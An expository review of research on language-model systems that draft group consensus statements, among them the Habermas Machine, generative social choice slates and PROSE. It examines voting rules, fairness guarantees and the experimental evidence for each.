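The only comparison with human ratings tested the stand-ins, not the finished statements. Blair and Larson used data from 42 people who had each written an opinion on abortion and rated five statements. The stand-ins' scores correlated positively with people's ratings, and more strongly when the stand-ins were given more of the person's opinion. Even with the full opinion, Blair and Larson call the correlation "still somewhat low". So it isn't yet clear that considering fairness while writing a statement would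 satisfy people more than choosing a good draft.

### A lottery, or a limited veto

Blair and Larson's other method uses the Nash rule and has a mathematical guarantee, but it produces a lottery over statements instead of a single statement. Suppose three members like only statement X, two like only statement Y, and each member's score is the probability that the lottery picks the statement they like. If X has probability *p*, the Nash product is *p*³(1 − *p*)², which is highest at *p* = 0.6, so the lottery picks X 60% of the time and Y 40%. The utilitarian rule would always pick X.

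The guarantee is that the lottery lies in the "ex-ante core", which means that no subgroup has a good reason to break away. A subgroup *S* of the *n* members is entitled to control a share |*S*|/*n* of the probability. It has a reason to leave if it could find another lottery *p′* for which

$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,U_i(p') \ge U_i(p) \quad \text{for every member } i \text{ of } S$$

with at least one member strictly better off. Here *U* is a member's expected score. In the example, the two people who like Y could use their 40% share to get Y 40% of the time. They have reason to leave if the group always picks X, but not if it uses the Nash lottery.

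The method uses the lottery to write a statement one token at a time. It looks at the lottery's statements that begin with the text so far, weighted by their probability, and gives each possible next token a probability equal to the share that continue with it. In a simulation with only 81 possible statements, the Nash lottery stayed in the core however polarised the members were, while the utilitarian choice gave subgroups more reason to leave as polarisation grew. Calculating the exact lottery is impractical for real statements because it requires listing every possible one, and even two options for each of 50 tokens would produce about a thousand trillion. Grouping tokens into larger chunks makes the problem smaller, but Blair and Larson prove that it can remove a statement everybody would have liked, and that there is no limit to how much worse the result can be.

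A lottery also probably doesn't give people what they want from a consensus statement, though it was a sensible way to get honest votes in the investment game. A group that asks for a joint statement will publish only one paragraph, and members who disagree with it won't take much comfort from knowing that another could have been drawn.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar guarantee for a single statement, using the proportional veto core, which Moulin introduced in 1981. A subgroup can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it. A subgroup with 30% of the people needs a 70% share, and larger subgroups need a smaller one. The core contains every statement that no subgroup can block.

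With five members and 16 candidates, one member could block a statement by preferring at least 13 others to it, so each member can rule out their bottom three. Two members could block a statement if they both preferred the same ten candidates to it. Three members would need seven such candidates, four would need four, and all five would need one. This protects a lone dissenter more than the utilitarian rule does, without letting that person decide the whole outcome, which the Rawlsian rule can allow.

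The guarantee depends on which alternatives the model writes, since blocking requires a share of them. If 15 of the 16 candidates favour one side, a subgroup on the other side has few alternatives it can use to block a statement. Chooi and colleagues accept that the mix of statements has to be broadly acceptable to the people involved, and they tested the idea only on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people. Their approach does have a practical advantage over a welfare function, because it needs only each member's ranking of the statements, so nobody has to assume that one person's 5 means the same as another's.

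## Ranked votes, and several statements in place of one

The Habermas Machine replaced the welfare functions used in 2022 with ranked voting. A reward model predicts how each member would rank 16 candidate statements, and a voting rule picks a winner from those rankings. According to Chooi and colleagues, the software does this four times with new drafts. This produces 64 drafts, but the members read only the four winners. They rank these themselves, and the same rule picks the group's statement.

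The researchers used only the order of the scores, which lost a good deal of information but meant they no longer had to compare strength of feeling between people. A member who rates everything between 5 and 7 can cast the same ballot as one who rates everything between 1 and 3. Tessler and colleagues describe the result as fair because each participant's vote has equal weight.

### Near-copies and split votes

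Rankings alone don't solve a problem that comes with letting a language model write the candidates, which is that a popular position may appear in several wordings. Suppose that nine people vote on X, a near-copy of it called X′, and a rival, Y:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | X | X′ | Y |
| 2 | X′ | X | Y |
| 4 | Y | X | X′ |

If the rule counts only first choices, Y wins with four votes, while the two versions of X get three and two. But five of the nine voters prefer either version of X to Y, and X would have won 5–4 if the model had never written X′.

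Comparing the candidates in pairs avoids this. X beats Y 5–4 and beats X′ 7–2, so X wins whether or not its copy is on the ballot. Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule with this property, which voting theorists call independence of clones. Clones are candidates that every voter ranks next to one another, and under such a rule, adding or removing one doesn't change which side wins.

### The Schulze method

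In pairwise comparison, sometimes no candidate beats all the others. Suppose four voters rank A, B, C, three rank B, C, A, and two rank C, A, B. Then A beats B 6–3, B beats C 7–2, and C beats A 5–4.

The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, settles such cycles by looking at indirect victories as well as direct ones. A path runs from one candidate to another through a series of head-to-head wins, and it is as strong as its weakest win, measured by the number of voters on the winning side. A has no direct win over C, but it beats B with 6 votes and B beats C with 7, so there is a path from A to C with strength 6. The strongest paths in each direction are:

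| Pair | Strongest path one way | Strongest path back | Better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A to B: 6 | B to C to A: 5 | A |
| A and C | A to B to C: 6 | C to A: 5 | A |
| B and C | B to C: 7 | C to A to B: 5 | B |

A wins because it has the stronger path against both rivals. In effect, the method sets aside the narrowest result in the cycle, C's 5–4 win over A.

The same ballots also show a limit of clone independence. Suppose B and C are two wordings of one position and A is the opposing position. Seven of the nine voters rank B and C next to each other, but the other two put A between them, perhaps because a phrase in B annoyed them. B and C are then not strictly clones, so the protection no longer applies. C would beat A 5–4 if B were not on the ballot, but A wins when B is included. Chooi and colleagues make the same objection in general terms, calling the property "brittle"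 because merely similar candidates can still change the outcome. In the Habermas Machine, small errors in the reward model could easily place a rival between two near-copies on someone's predicted ballot.

### What a ranking leaves out

Suppose that three members of a group rate statement P at 6 and statement Q at 5, while the other two rate P at 1 and Q at 6. Everyone finds Q acceptable, but two people strongly reject P. The average, the Nash product and the lowest score all favour Q. A ranked vote picks P by three to two, which is awkward for a system meant to find common ground. This happens because the ballots don't show that the majority's preference is slight and the minority's is strong.

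For this reason, Chooi and colleagues argue that the Schulze method is unsuitable. If one candidate beats every other in pairwise comparisons, however narrowly, the method elects it. If more than half of the voters rank one set of candidates above all the rest, the winner comes from that set. Tessler and colleagues found that minorities had some influence on the statements, but Chooi and colleagues point out that this holds on average and does not guarantee protection for the minority in any particular group.

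In their example, a model writes 99 neutral drafts and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral drafts as interchangeable, a clone-independent voting rule counts them as one, so a slight majority that enjoys the insult can elect it. Under the proportional veto core, any group of more than 1% of voters who prefer the other 99 drafts could block the insult.

The disagreement is about whether it should matter how often the model writes a statement. If the model is reasonably neutral, an unusual draft is probably fringe, and giving weight to frequency protects minorities. If the model leans to one side, the Schulze method is better because it would largely ignore duplicates.

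A ranking of 16 candidates contains some information about intensity, since a person who puts a statement last probably dislikes it more than a person who puts it second. The Schulze method discards this information, but vote by veto, a simple alternative from Moulin, who devised the veto core, uses it. Members take turns striking out their least favourite candidates. With five members and 16 candidates, each strikes three, and the one that remains is always in the veto core. The order of turns can change the winner, so the group has to choose the order by lot. In the example of P and Q, the two dissenters would very likely have struck P.

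In Chooi and colleagues' tests on simulated preferences, the Schulze method sometimes picked statements well outside the veto core. Asking a language model directly for a common-ground statement worked well unless the model was poorly tuned to the population. No experiment has yet compared these rules with real groups.

### A slate of statements

All these rules return one text, and some populations have no text that most people would sign. *Generative Social Choice*, by Sara Fish and six colleagues, instead proposes returning a slate, a small set of statements chosen together to represent everybody. The paper begins with the limits of ordinary voting, using the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum. Voters could only keep the status quo or leave the European Union, however popular an option in between might have been. A language model can write options that nobody listed in advance.

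The method sends the model two kinds of query. A *discriminative query* has the model predict how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement, which is the job of the reward model in DeepMind's systems. A *generative query* has it write a new statement that suits *r* people in a set, meaning one whose *r*th-highest rating within the set is as high as possible. The answer is a lowest common denominator if *r* is the size of the set, but may please only one person if *r* is 1.

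To represent *n* people with *k* statements, the process generates a statement that suits *n/k* of them, assigns it to the *n/k* people who would rate it highest, and sets them aside. It then repeats this with the remaining people until it has *k* statements. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people.

### Balanced justified representation

Fish and colleagues prove that this process satisfies a condition they call balanced justified representation. It requires an assignment of people to statements, with equal numbers for each statement, that leaves no sizeable group with a shared complaint. Write *u* for a person's rating of a statement and ω(*i*) for the statement that represents person *i*. A group *S* of at least *n/k* people has a complaint if there is some statement α and some threshold θ for which

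$$u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta > u_i(\omega(i)) \quad \text{for every member } i \text{ of } S$$

Suppose ten people discuss speed limits, and six want lower limits while four want to keep the present ones. A slate has five statements, and each must represent two people. If one statement favours lower limits and four favour keeping the present ones, everybody can find a statement they like, so a weaker condition that didn't require equal numbers would accept the slate. But the one statement for lower limits can represent only two people, which leaves the other four who want lower limits with statements they reject. Any two of those four could ask for another statement in favour of lower limits, so the slate fails. A slate with three statements for lower limits and two for keeping the present ones passes.

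The threshold is shared because a more generous condition can be impossible to meet. Fish and colleagues give an example with six people in two separate trios, each with cyclic preferences like those of the nine voters above. A slate of three statements gives one trio at most one, and two members of that trio would always both prefer a different statement.

Fish and colleagues also chose to judge how well a slate serves each person by the single statement that represents them, not by their total agreement with the whole slate. Suppose two people each have a statement that they rate 3 and the other rates 0, and both rate two milder statements 2. Adding up ratings favours the two mild statements, which give each person a total of 4, over the two specific ones, which give each person 3. Balanced justified representation requires the specific ones. They wanted to avoid slates of vague, inoffensive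 statements, which is the opposite of what a consensus system needs.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a large enough group had a complaint about the finished slate. When the process first set aside one of its members, the whole group was still there, so the model could have returned the statement they all wanted. The statement it did return must therefore have done at least as well for *n/k* people. The member set aside was among the *n/k* who liked that statement most, and so rated it at θ or higher, which contradicts the complaint.

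This assumes that the model answers both kinds of question perfectly and can read everyone's opinions at once. Fish and colleagues show that if it can read only an eighth of the people's opinions at a time, any process that guarantees representation needs a number of generative queries that grows exponentially. For 1,000 people and five statements, their formula gives about 7 million queries. This result comes from artificial cases in which every small set of people has a statement that only they like, and these statements crowd out the broadly popular ones.

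Real opinions probably have more structure. For example, people at both ends of a debate rarely love a statement that everyone in the middle rejects. If preferences are structured in this way, a random sample of people is enough for each query. The sample size doesn't depend on the population, but it depends heavily on the number of statements. When opinions vary along three dimensions, a slate of five statements with a one-in-a-million chance of failure requires a sample of about 12,000 people multiplied by an unspecified constant. This result would help with a national consultation but would be of little use for a survey of 100 people.

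### The abortion study

Fish and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o for both kinds of query, without further training. In August 2024 they tested the process on abortion policy with 100 US residents, chosen to match the country on gender and 2020 presidential vote. Participants answered four open questions, wrote a three-sentence summary of their position and rated how well five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The median participant spent 26 minutes on this, compared with the five minutes DeepMind's participants had.

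In a test of its predictions, GPT-4o guessed each person's rating of one example statement from their answers and their ratings of the other four. Its guesses were off by 0.93 points on average. Given two ratings that differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. Accuracy was still 83.3% when the two ratings were of the same statement by different people, so the model was predicting differences between people as well as differences in how popular the statements were.

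Writing the statements was harder, because GPT-4o couldn't reliably work out which people in a large set might agree, and its statements hardly changed when *r* changed. To solve this, the researchers used clustering software to find like-minded people and had GPT-4o write a statement for each cluster of up to 20 people. The system then kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

A second sample of 100 people rated the five resulting statements and five others that GPT-4o had written in a single step after reading all the first sample's answers. For each slate of five, the researchers matched 20 people to each statement, choosing the matching that gave the highest average rating.

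| | Slate from the process | Slate from a single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| "Exceptionally" represented | 54 people | 50 people |
| "Excellently" represented | 30 people | 28 people |
| Less than "well" represented | 1 person | 3 people |
| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 people | 9 people |

The study's main result is that 84 people were in the top two categories. With the single prompt alone, the number was 78, which suggests that most of the success came from giving people five different statements and matching them afterwards. The researchers found no complaint against either slate from the 20 people needed to break the guarantee, but they could only check the ten statements that people had rated, so they accept that this doesn't settle whether either slate meets the guarantee. Abortion was also a fairly easy subject, because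 GPT-4o must have seen the main American positions many times in training.

As a safeguard, Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on one another's statements as well as on the slate. The organisers would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement gave a large enough group reason to object to the slate.

### PROSE: a budget of words

In 2025 Niclas Boehmer, Fish and Ariel Procaccia published a sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, with a system named PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine). PROSE needs only some text from each person, not ratings or survey answers. The user sets a total length in words instead of a number of statements. With 160 words for 80 people, each person's share is two words, so a 20-word statement has to represent ten people. A large group can get one long statement or several statements, and a small group can get a short one.

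The sequel also shows how model errors weaken the guarantee. If predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β points and drafted statements can fall short by up to δ points, the guarantee only rules out a group being more than 2β + δ points worse off. With an error of one point each, that is three points on PROSE's six-point scale, which makes the guarantee weak. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no process with the same errors can have a better guarantee. Moreover, β is the largest error the model ever makes, so an average error of 0.93 gives little information about it.

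They tested PROSE on three sets of 80 online drug reviews, and on comments from 41 people in a public discussion about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The reviewers weren't available to judge the slates, so GPT-4o did it, scoring how well each person's assigned statement suited them from 1 to 6. The averages were:

| Method | Birth control, even spread of ratings | Birth control, extreme and middling ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
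|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 | 3.87 | 3.39 | 3.54 |
| Five statements of any length | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 2.76 |
| One statement per cluster of people | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.79 |
| Single prompt with people's texts | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.75 | 3.06 |
| Single prompt with the topic only | 2.58 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 2.54 |

PROSE came first everywhere, even though the slates of five statements were two to three times longer. Boehmer and colleagues call all the gains statistically significant, but two of the four comparisons on the obesity reviews are not significant at the usual 5% level. One of these is with the prompt that contained no reviews, so GPT-4o could guess roughly what patients would say about that drug.

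The main weakness is that GPT-4o both wrote the statements and judged them. The researchers gave the judge a different, more expensive prompt and report that its scores correlated only weakly with the predictions PROSE used. The weak correlation makes the test more independent, but it also means that at least one of the two sets of ratings was a poor measure of what people thought. PROSE took 31 to 65 minutes per slate, whereas the Habermas Machine takes seconds to write a statement for five people.

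### How large a group can be

DeepMind's groups had at most five members in both the 2022 and 2024 studies. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the method could serve hundreds of people if it used a newer model that can read more text at once, such as Gemini 1.5, which they say could take in a thousand opinions. That many would fit, since opinions in their study averaged 65 words and a thousand would come to about 65,000 words. Predicting the votes wouldn't be a problem either, because the computation grows only in proportion to the number of people.

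The model is less certain to write a good statement from so much material. Fish and colleagues note that models may use very long inputs poorly, and Boehmer and colleagues found that PROSE's drafting got worse when it had to cover too many people with diverse opinions. Their systems handled 100 and 80 people by writing for smaller clusters. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that one statement for a large group might become short and bland.

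The essay proposes splitting a thousand residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, then one for everybody. People could inspect the statements at each level. Nobody has tested this, and, as with electoral districts, the result could depend on how people are grouped. Suppose each table's statement follows its majority and counts as one vote at the next level. A 40% minority spread evenly over the tables would lose at every table, so its view would be gone after the first round. A minority of 216 could decide the final statement if six of them sat at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Real statements would be compromises, so the effect would be weaker, but the organisers would need to check for it.

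Chooi and colleagues avoid tables by sampling both drafts and voters. The number of samples they need depends on how closely the result must approach the veto core, not on the size of the population. Sixteen drafts would be rather few, because by their formula, 16 drafts have a 95% chance of including a statement that meets the standard only if each subgroup's share is counted as about 19 percentage points smaller than it is, which is nearly one person in a group of five.

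### What each form hides

A single statement without a published vote doesn't show how divided the group was. "We believe the current limits are appropriate" reads the same whether all five members agreed or only three did. A slate shows the division and its rough proportions. Three of the five abortion statements clearly favoured abortion rights, one clearly opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of hardship. Fish and colleagues note that this fits polls in which 63% of Americans say abortion should be legal in all or most cases.

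But a slate doesn't show what people could accept together. The process writes each statement for one bloc, so nothing pushes it toward a policy that several blocs would tolerate. The average rating across all ten statements in the abortion study was only 2.74, between "moderately" and "well", so people mostly felt well represented by their own statement and not by the others. A legislator would learn from such a slate what the public thinks, but would still have to find the compromise. A slate is of little use to a group of five, since five statements would more or less repeat the members' own opinions.

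A slate also leaves out views held by too few people to earn a place. One of the statements from the single prompt called for making abortion a crime in all cases. Five people said that it captured their view "exceptionally" and rated their assigned statement on the other slate lower. That slate left out their position because a group needed 20 people to claim a statement. PROSE's word budget would help a little, since four people out of 80 could claim eight words, enough to state a position but not to give a reason for it.

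## Revising a statement after criticism

A group that gets a single statement could still tell the drafter what is wrong with it, but the 2022 procedure gave members no way to do so. Their ratings could help train a later model but couldn't change the statement.

People write their opinions before any draft exists, so those opinions can't include objections to what the draft adds. None of the three people who discussed speed limits had proposed an education campaign, so none had said whether they wanted one. Blair and Larson reprint a worse example from the Habermas Machine's own data, the statement for a group that discussed whether we are living in a golden age of democracy. It mentioned the high hopes that followed the Second World War and the fall of the Iron Curtain, which no member had brought up. It also attributed to the whole group a complaint about "the loud voices of minority groups",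 which had bothered only one of the five members. Blair and Larson don't say whether this was a first or a revised statement, so the group may already have had a chance to object.

The Habermas Machine's main addition to the 2022 design was a second round of drafting, based on members' criticisms of the first statement.

### A mediator who meets people separately

Tessler and colleagues modelled the procedure on a "caucus mediator", who meets each party to a dispute in private and then proposes something meant to be acceptable to all of them. The usual alternative is a joint session, where the parties argue in the same room. In a private meeting, people can admit what they would settle for without conceding it in front of the other side, and a confident speaker can't take up everyone else's time.

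The Habermas Machine follows this model strictly. Participants do not see one another's opinions or criticisms, and learn what the others think only from the statements that the system writes for the group (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025, *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*). Tessler and colleagues argue that this avoids some problems of in-person discussion, such as unequal contributions and the pressure to say what sounds respectable. They accept that it also loses nonverbal cues and the chance to build relationships.

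A human mediator can also ask questions, for example to find out which of a party's demands really matter, and go back and forth between the parties as often as necessary. The Habermas Machine has no step for asking questions, and it gets only two short texts from each person and goes back to the group once, although its design would allow more rounds.

### One round in 15 minutes

Groups usually had five members and discussed three questions in about an hour. Each question took roughly 15 minutes:

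1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion in private.
2. The system returns several statements. Members rate each one for agreement and for quality, then rank them all.
3. The Schulze method picks a winner from the members' rankings, and everybody sees it.
4. Each member writes a short criticism of the winner, again in private.
5. The drafting model reads the opinions, the winning statement and the criticisms, and writes new candidates. The reward model predicts each member's ranking from that member's opinion and criticism, and the system returns a new set of statements.
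6. Members rate and rank the revised statements, and the same rule picks a second winner.
7. Each member chooses between the first winner and the revised one.
8. Each member answers a short survey about whether and how their view has changed.

In the standard set-up, members read four statements in each phase, which came to around 1,000 words per question. They knew that an algorithm had written these statements. They also rated their agreement with the position statements before the first question and after the last.

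In step 4, people could approve or half-approve of the statement as well as object to it, so "criticism" is a slightly misleading word for what they wrote. Jarrett and colleagues print one real example, from a group discussing a wealth tax. The participant agreed that some form of the tax should be mandatory, but added "as I said earlier" that rich people would leave the country if it were too severe. The system already had this person's opinion, so the criticism added little new information about their views. It did show that the draft had not given the point enough weight, and that the person cared enough to repeat it.

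### Five people discuss compulsory voting

The forum post *habermas machine* follows one real group from the paper's supplement through the procedure. The group's five members discussed whether voting should be compulsory. Tessler and colleagues were using the session to test parts of their system, so each of the four statements came from a different version of it. One version was the full Habermas Machine. Another used the fine-tuned drafting model but returned a single draft without a simulated election. The other two used the original Chinchilla, one with the election and one without.

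The full system's statement won the first vote. It acknowledged that compulsory voting might have benefits but mostly opposed it. It also proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout, which none of the five had suggested. As with the education campaign in the speed-limit statement, the system offered the losing side a mild measure that the winning side had no particular reason to oppose.

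The members then wrote their criticisms, and the four versions each wrote a revised statement. All four statements differed from the first winner only in minor details. This time the statement from the fine-tuned model without an election won. Because the statements were so similar, the result is weak evidence about which version was better.

By this stage participant 1 had stopped taking part, and the post gives no reason. At the end, four of the five agreed that the government should not fine people for failing to vote, and participant 1 still disagreed.

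This session shows two ways the second round can achieve little, though one session can't show how the procedure usually goes. The criticisms may lead to only small changes, and the person with the most to object to may drop out before the revision. A dropout in a voluntary online study means one lost data point, but in a real consultation it would make the final statement look more widely supported than it was.

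### Whether the revision helps

Tessler and colleagues tested the second round on three new cohorts, with 1,692 people in 349 groups and 1,047 rounds of deliberation. In step 7, participants chose between the first winner and the revised winner. They preferred the revised statement in 68% of choices in the first cohort, 64% in the second and 66% in the third. The confidence intervals extend two or three percentage points either way, and the preference remained after the researchers adjusted for statement length. The representative sample of 200 people also preferred the revised statements.

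Participants preferred the revised statement by about two to one, which is substantial, but this alone doesn't show that the criticisms improved it. The revised statement always came last, so it was fresher in people's minds. Participants had also put more work into it, and Tessler and colleagues cite "effort justification", the tendency to value a result more after working for it. Writing a criticism of the first statement may also have made participants more aware of its faults, and nobody had yet been asked to criticize the second.

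To check whether people simply liked any statement that followed their own hard work, the researchers recruited another 245 people in 50 groups. These participants wrote opinions, ranked first statements and wrote criticisms as before. They then received some statements from a Habermas Machine that had been given the criticisms and some from one that had not. Participants had made the same effort before seeing either kind of statement and had criticised neither, so if effort alone explained the preference, they should have liked both kinds equally.

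The groups gave better rankings to the statements that used the criticisms. The estimated effect was 0.34 (standard error 0.12), and it was still significant after adjusting for length. This is good evidence that the content of the criticisms helps, and that effort and novelty can't fully explain the preference.

The effect may be smaller than the first three cohorts suggest, however. If the estimate is a log-odds, as is usual for this kind of model, the odds of preferring a statement that used the criticisms are about

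$$e^{0.34} \approx 1.4$$

which corresponds to a split of 58% to 42% between two statements, with a 95% interval of roughly 53% to 64%. The corresponding odds in the three cohorts ran from 1.8 to 2.1. The two sets of numbers come from different tasks, so the comparison is only rough. Still, it would be unsurprising if a fair part of the original two-to-one preference came from order, effort or fault-finding, with the criticisms themselves accounting for the rest.

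The experiment also doesn't show how the criticisms help. The drafting model can use them to remove an unpopular claim or add a missing condition. The reward model also receives them, and may predict each person's votes better with a second text from that person. Giving the criticisms to only one of the two models would separate these effects. If the gain came mainly from better predictions, a shorter procedure that asked people for longer opinions at the start might work nearly as well.

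### How much one critic can change

Revision can improve statements on average even if some objections have no effect. Jarrett and colleagues provide some evidence on this from a study of whether a language model could stand in for a participant, which they tested at the criticism step. Their data covered 1,662 rounds with 2,290 people. They fine-tuned two small models, with about 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to predict a person's criticism from the question, that person's opinion and the draft. In rounds that the models had not trained on, they then replaced real criticisms with artificial ones, had the Habermas Machine revise the statement again, and compared the result with the original revision.

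Replacing one randomly chosen member's criticism with an artificial one made little difference to the revised statement, as judged by PaLM 2, a much larger Google model. Even when the smaller model wrote the criticism without any fine-tuning, the revised statement scored only 13% below the ceiling, which was the score of the original revision against itself. When the same model replaced everyone's criticisms, the gap was 30%. Jarrett and colleagues attribute the small effect of replacing one criticism to the Habermas Machine, which in their experience "disregards outlier critiques".

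This is roughly what one would expect from the design, since the drafting model reads five criticisms together and a lone critic has one of five ballots in both the simulated and the real election. But it seems slightly at odds with the finding, covered in a later section, that revised statements give minorities more than their proportional weight. Both could be true if two dissenters' criticisms reinforce each other while a single unusual complaint has little effect. Neither study tested this directly.

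When the fine-tuned stand-ins wrote one member's criticism, or every member's, a version of the reward model predicted about as much agreement with the resulting statement as with the one based on real criticisms. If that prediction is right, a person's criticism is largely predictable from their opinion and the draft, and the second round adds little information that the system couldn't have predicted. But the reward model could easily miss an objection that only the real person would have thought of. Jarrett and colleagues say that future work needs to check the results with people, and that they built the stand-ins for simulations, not to replace human participants.

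The paper's examples suggest that a model standing in for a person can miss their objections. In the wealth-tax case, the larger fine-tuned model did well and warned that a severe tax would make people leave. The smaller one agreed with the statement and wrote that the statement captured "the nuances of the issue well". Someone relying on the smaller model would have approved a draft they wanted to change.

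In larger groups, the problem may instead be that everyone's additions end up in the text. Blair and Larson ran the published Habermas Machine procedure on the comments of 41 people in Bowling Green, using a small prompted model that also wrote the criticisms. The revised statement asked for faster internet, traffic cameras, arts education, tenants' rights, support for refugees, public transport and enforcement of parking rules. The best of four ordinary drafts covered similar ground in more general terms, and its worst score from any stand-in was much better. This was a single run, and the drafting model might have written a list even without the criticisms, but a statement that tries to answer 41 critics could well turn into a list.

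### What changed between 2022 and 2024

The second round was the most visible change, but Tessler and colleagues also altered the training data, the reward model and the method for choosing a winner.

| | 2022 system | Habermas Machine |
|---|---|---|
| What each member writes | an opinion | an opinion and a criticism |
| People supplying training data | 1,524 | 2,473 |
| Examples for the drafting model | 3,880 statements, over two rounds | roughly 5,000 in each of three rounds |
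| Judgements that train the reward model | seven-point agreement ratings | rankings of four statements |
| Size of the reward model | 70 billion parameters | 1.4 billion parameters |
| Selection rule | welfare function, usually the average | Schulze method |
| Rounds of drafting | one | two |
| Questions in a session | four, in 45 to 60 minutes | three, in about an hour |

Judging by the last row, adding a second round means covering roughly one fewer question per session. That is a small loss for an experiment, but an assembly with a long agenda would cover perhaps a quarter fewer questions in return for statements that participants moderately prefer.

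It is hard to say how much each of the other changes contributed. The seven evaluation experiments listed in the 2024 paper remove components from the Habermas Machine, withhold the criticisms, or compare the system with human mediators and with a plain exchange of opinions. None compares it with the 2022 system. The criticisms have therefore been tested in a controlled experiment, but the moves from ratings to rankings and from a welfare function to the Schulze method have had no comparable test with real groups.

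## Testing the statements against alternatives

A rating of 5 out of 7 means little by itself, since people may rate almost any reasonable paragraph that highly. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues therefore compared their system with simpler versions of itself and with the opinions that group members had written. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues compared the Habermas Machine with people paid to write the same kind of statement.

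### What a win rate measures

The main 2022 evaluation had 530 participants discuss familiar topics in groups of five and 267 discuss topics kept out of training in groups of four. Four systems each wrote two statements per question, and group members rated all eight. The full system generated 16 drafts with a fine-tuned model and picked the one with the highest predicted average agreement. The second system returned a single draft from the same model. The other two were the original Chinchilla with few-shot and zero-shot prompts.

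To compare two systems on one question, the researchers averaged the group's agreement ratings for each statement, and then averaged the scores of each system's two statements. The system with the higher score won the round. They dropped ties, so

$$\text{win rate of A over B} = \frac{\text{rounds where A scored higher}}{\text{rounds where A scored higher} + \text{rounds where B scored higher}}$$

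They also repeated the calculation with the lowest rating in the group instead of the average.

If we take one statement from each system, the discussion about smoking in the home shows how the two versions can differ. The full system's statement had an average rating of 5.5 and a lowest rating of 3, so it beats the other two statements in both versions. The single draft beats the few-shot statement on average rating (4 to 3.5), but both have a lowest rating of 2, so this round would be left out of the second calculation.

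A win rate counts a win by half a point the same as a win by two points. It also leaves out ties, so if two systems tie in 40 rounds out of 100 and one of them wins 42 of the other 60, its win rate is 70%, although it did better in only 42% of rounds. A high win rate doesn't show that people liked the winning statements, because a bad statement can beat a worse one. A system can also win a round when some group members preferred the other statement. The third member of the smoking group, who wanted a ban, rated the losing few-shot statement 6 and the winning one 3, but the round still counts as a clear win for the full system.

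### Results against simpler systems

The full system beat both prompted versions of Chinchilla more than 70% of the time, and it also won when the researchers compared statements by their lowest or median rating. Its lead over a single draft from the same fine-tuned model was reliable but much smaller. Bakker and colleagues describe that lead as similar to the large system's over the small one, which it beat 59.4% of the time.

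The results were about the same on topics left out of the fine-tuning data. That is reassuring, but the questions on those topics came from the same list of British policy questions as the fine-tuning data, and Chinchilla's original training data presumably covered most of the subjects.

It is less clear why people preferred the full system's statements. Quality ratings rose along with agreement ratings, so part of the gain may come from clearer writing. The researchers say the gains were largest at the top of the agreement scale, perhaps because their participants were similar enough to accept most statements anyway. Moving a contented member from 6 to 7 raises the group's average as much as moving a dissenter from 3 to 4, but a group that needs a joint statement would much prefer the second.

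### Divided groups

To see whether the system helped groups that disagreed, the researchers looked only at divisive questions. They sorted ratings into agreement and disagreement, left out neutral ones, and asked whether each statement divided the group less than the original position statement had. For example, if members split 3–2 on lowering the speed limit and then 4–1 in favor of the system's statement, the statement was less divisive. They also counted the rounds in which a system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

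| System | Statements less divisive than the position statement | Rounds with a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 65.6% | 40.8% |
| Single draft, fine-tuned | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Few-shot | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| Zero-shot | 54.6% | 33.8% |

The 11-point difference between the top and bottom rows is a better measure of the effect of training than the 65.6%. A position statement is a blunt claim, so almost any paragraph that adds a condition or two will divide people less, and even the zero-shot model's paragraphs did so more than half the time.

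In the last column, a single draft from the fine-tuned model did no better than the prompted models, and the whole gain came from having the reward model choose among 16 candidates. For the average ratings on familiar topics, by contrast, fine-tuning mattered more than selection. One explanation is that fine-tuning produced statements that people liked more, but finding one that nobody opposed required choosing among several. The 95% intervals are wide (35.4% to 46.2% for the full system and 28.7% to 39.2% for zero-shot), so I would treat this as tentative.

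The 40.8% unanimity rate in divided rounds is probably also higher than a real group would see. Each system showed two statements per round, and the researchers seem to have counted a round if everybody agreed with either one. If so, a group that received only one statement would reach unanimity between 20% and 41% of the time, depending on how often both statements succeed together. If they succeeded independently, the figure would be about 23%.

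### Against the members' own opinions

A group without a mediator could adopt whichever member's opinion the others liked best. To test the system against this option, the researchers recruited 189 people for familiar topics and 186 for unfamiliar ones, all in groups of four. The system wrote three statements from the group's opinions. Each member then rated the statements and the other three members' opinions, without knowing who had written which opinion.

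| Comparison for each member | Familiar topics | Unfamiliar topics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the three statements against average rating of the three opinions | 78% (75–80) | 76% (74–79) |
| Favourite statement against favourite opinion | 65% (61–69) | 59.5% (56–63) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. Bakker and colleagues describe the rates on the two sets of topics as similar, which is fair for the first row but slightly overstates the similarity in the second. They also report a larger advantage on divisive questions than on others, but the win rates were 66% and 63%, and their intervals overlap almost completely.

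The first row is a weak test, because the people who wrote the opinions were not trying to win agreement. They were told to give "your own, personal opinion" and justify it. They had not seen anyone else's view, whereas the system was given all four opinions, including the rater's own. In a group split two against two, each member reads two opinions from the other side and one from their own, which lowers the average rating regardless of how well the opinions are written.

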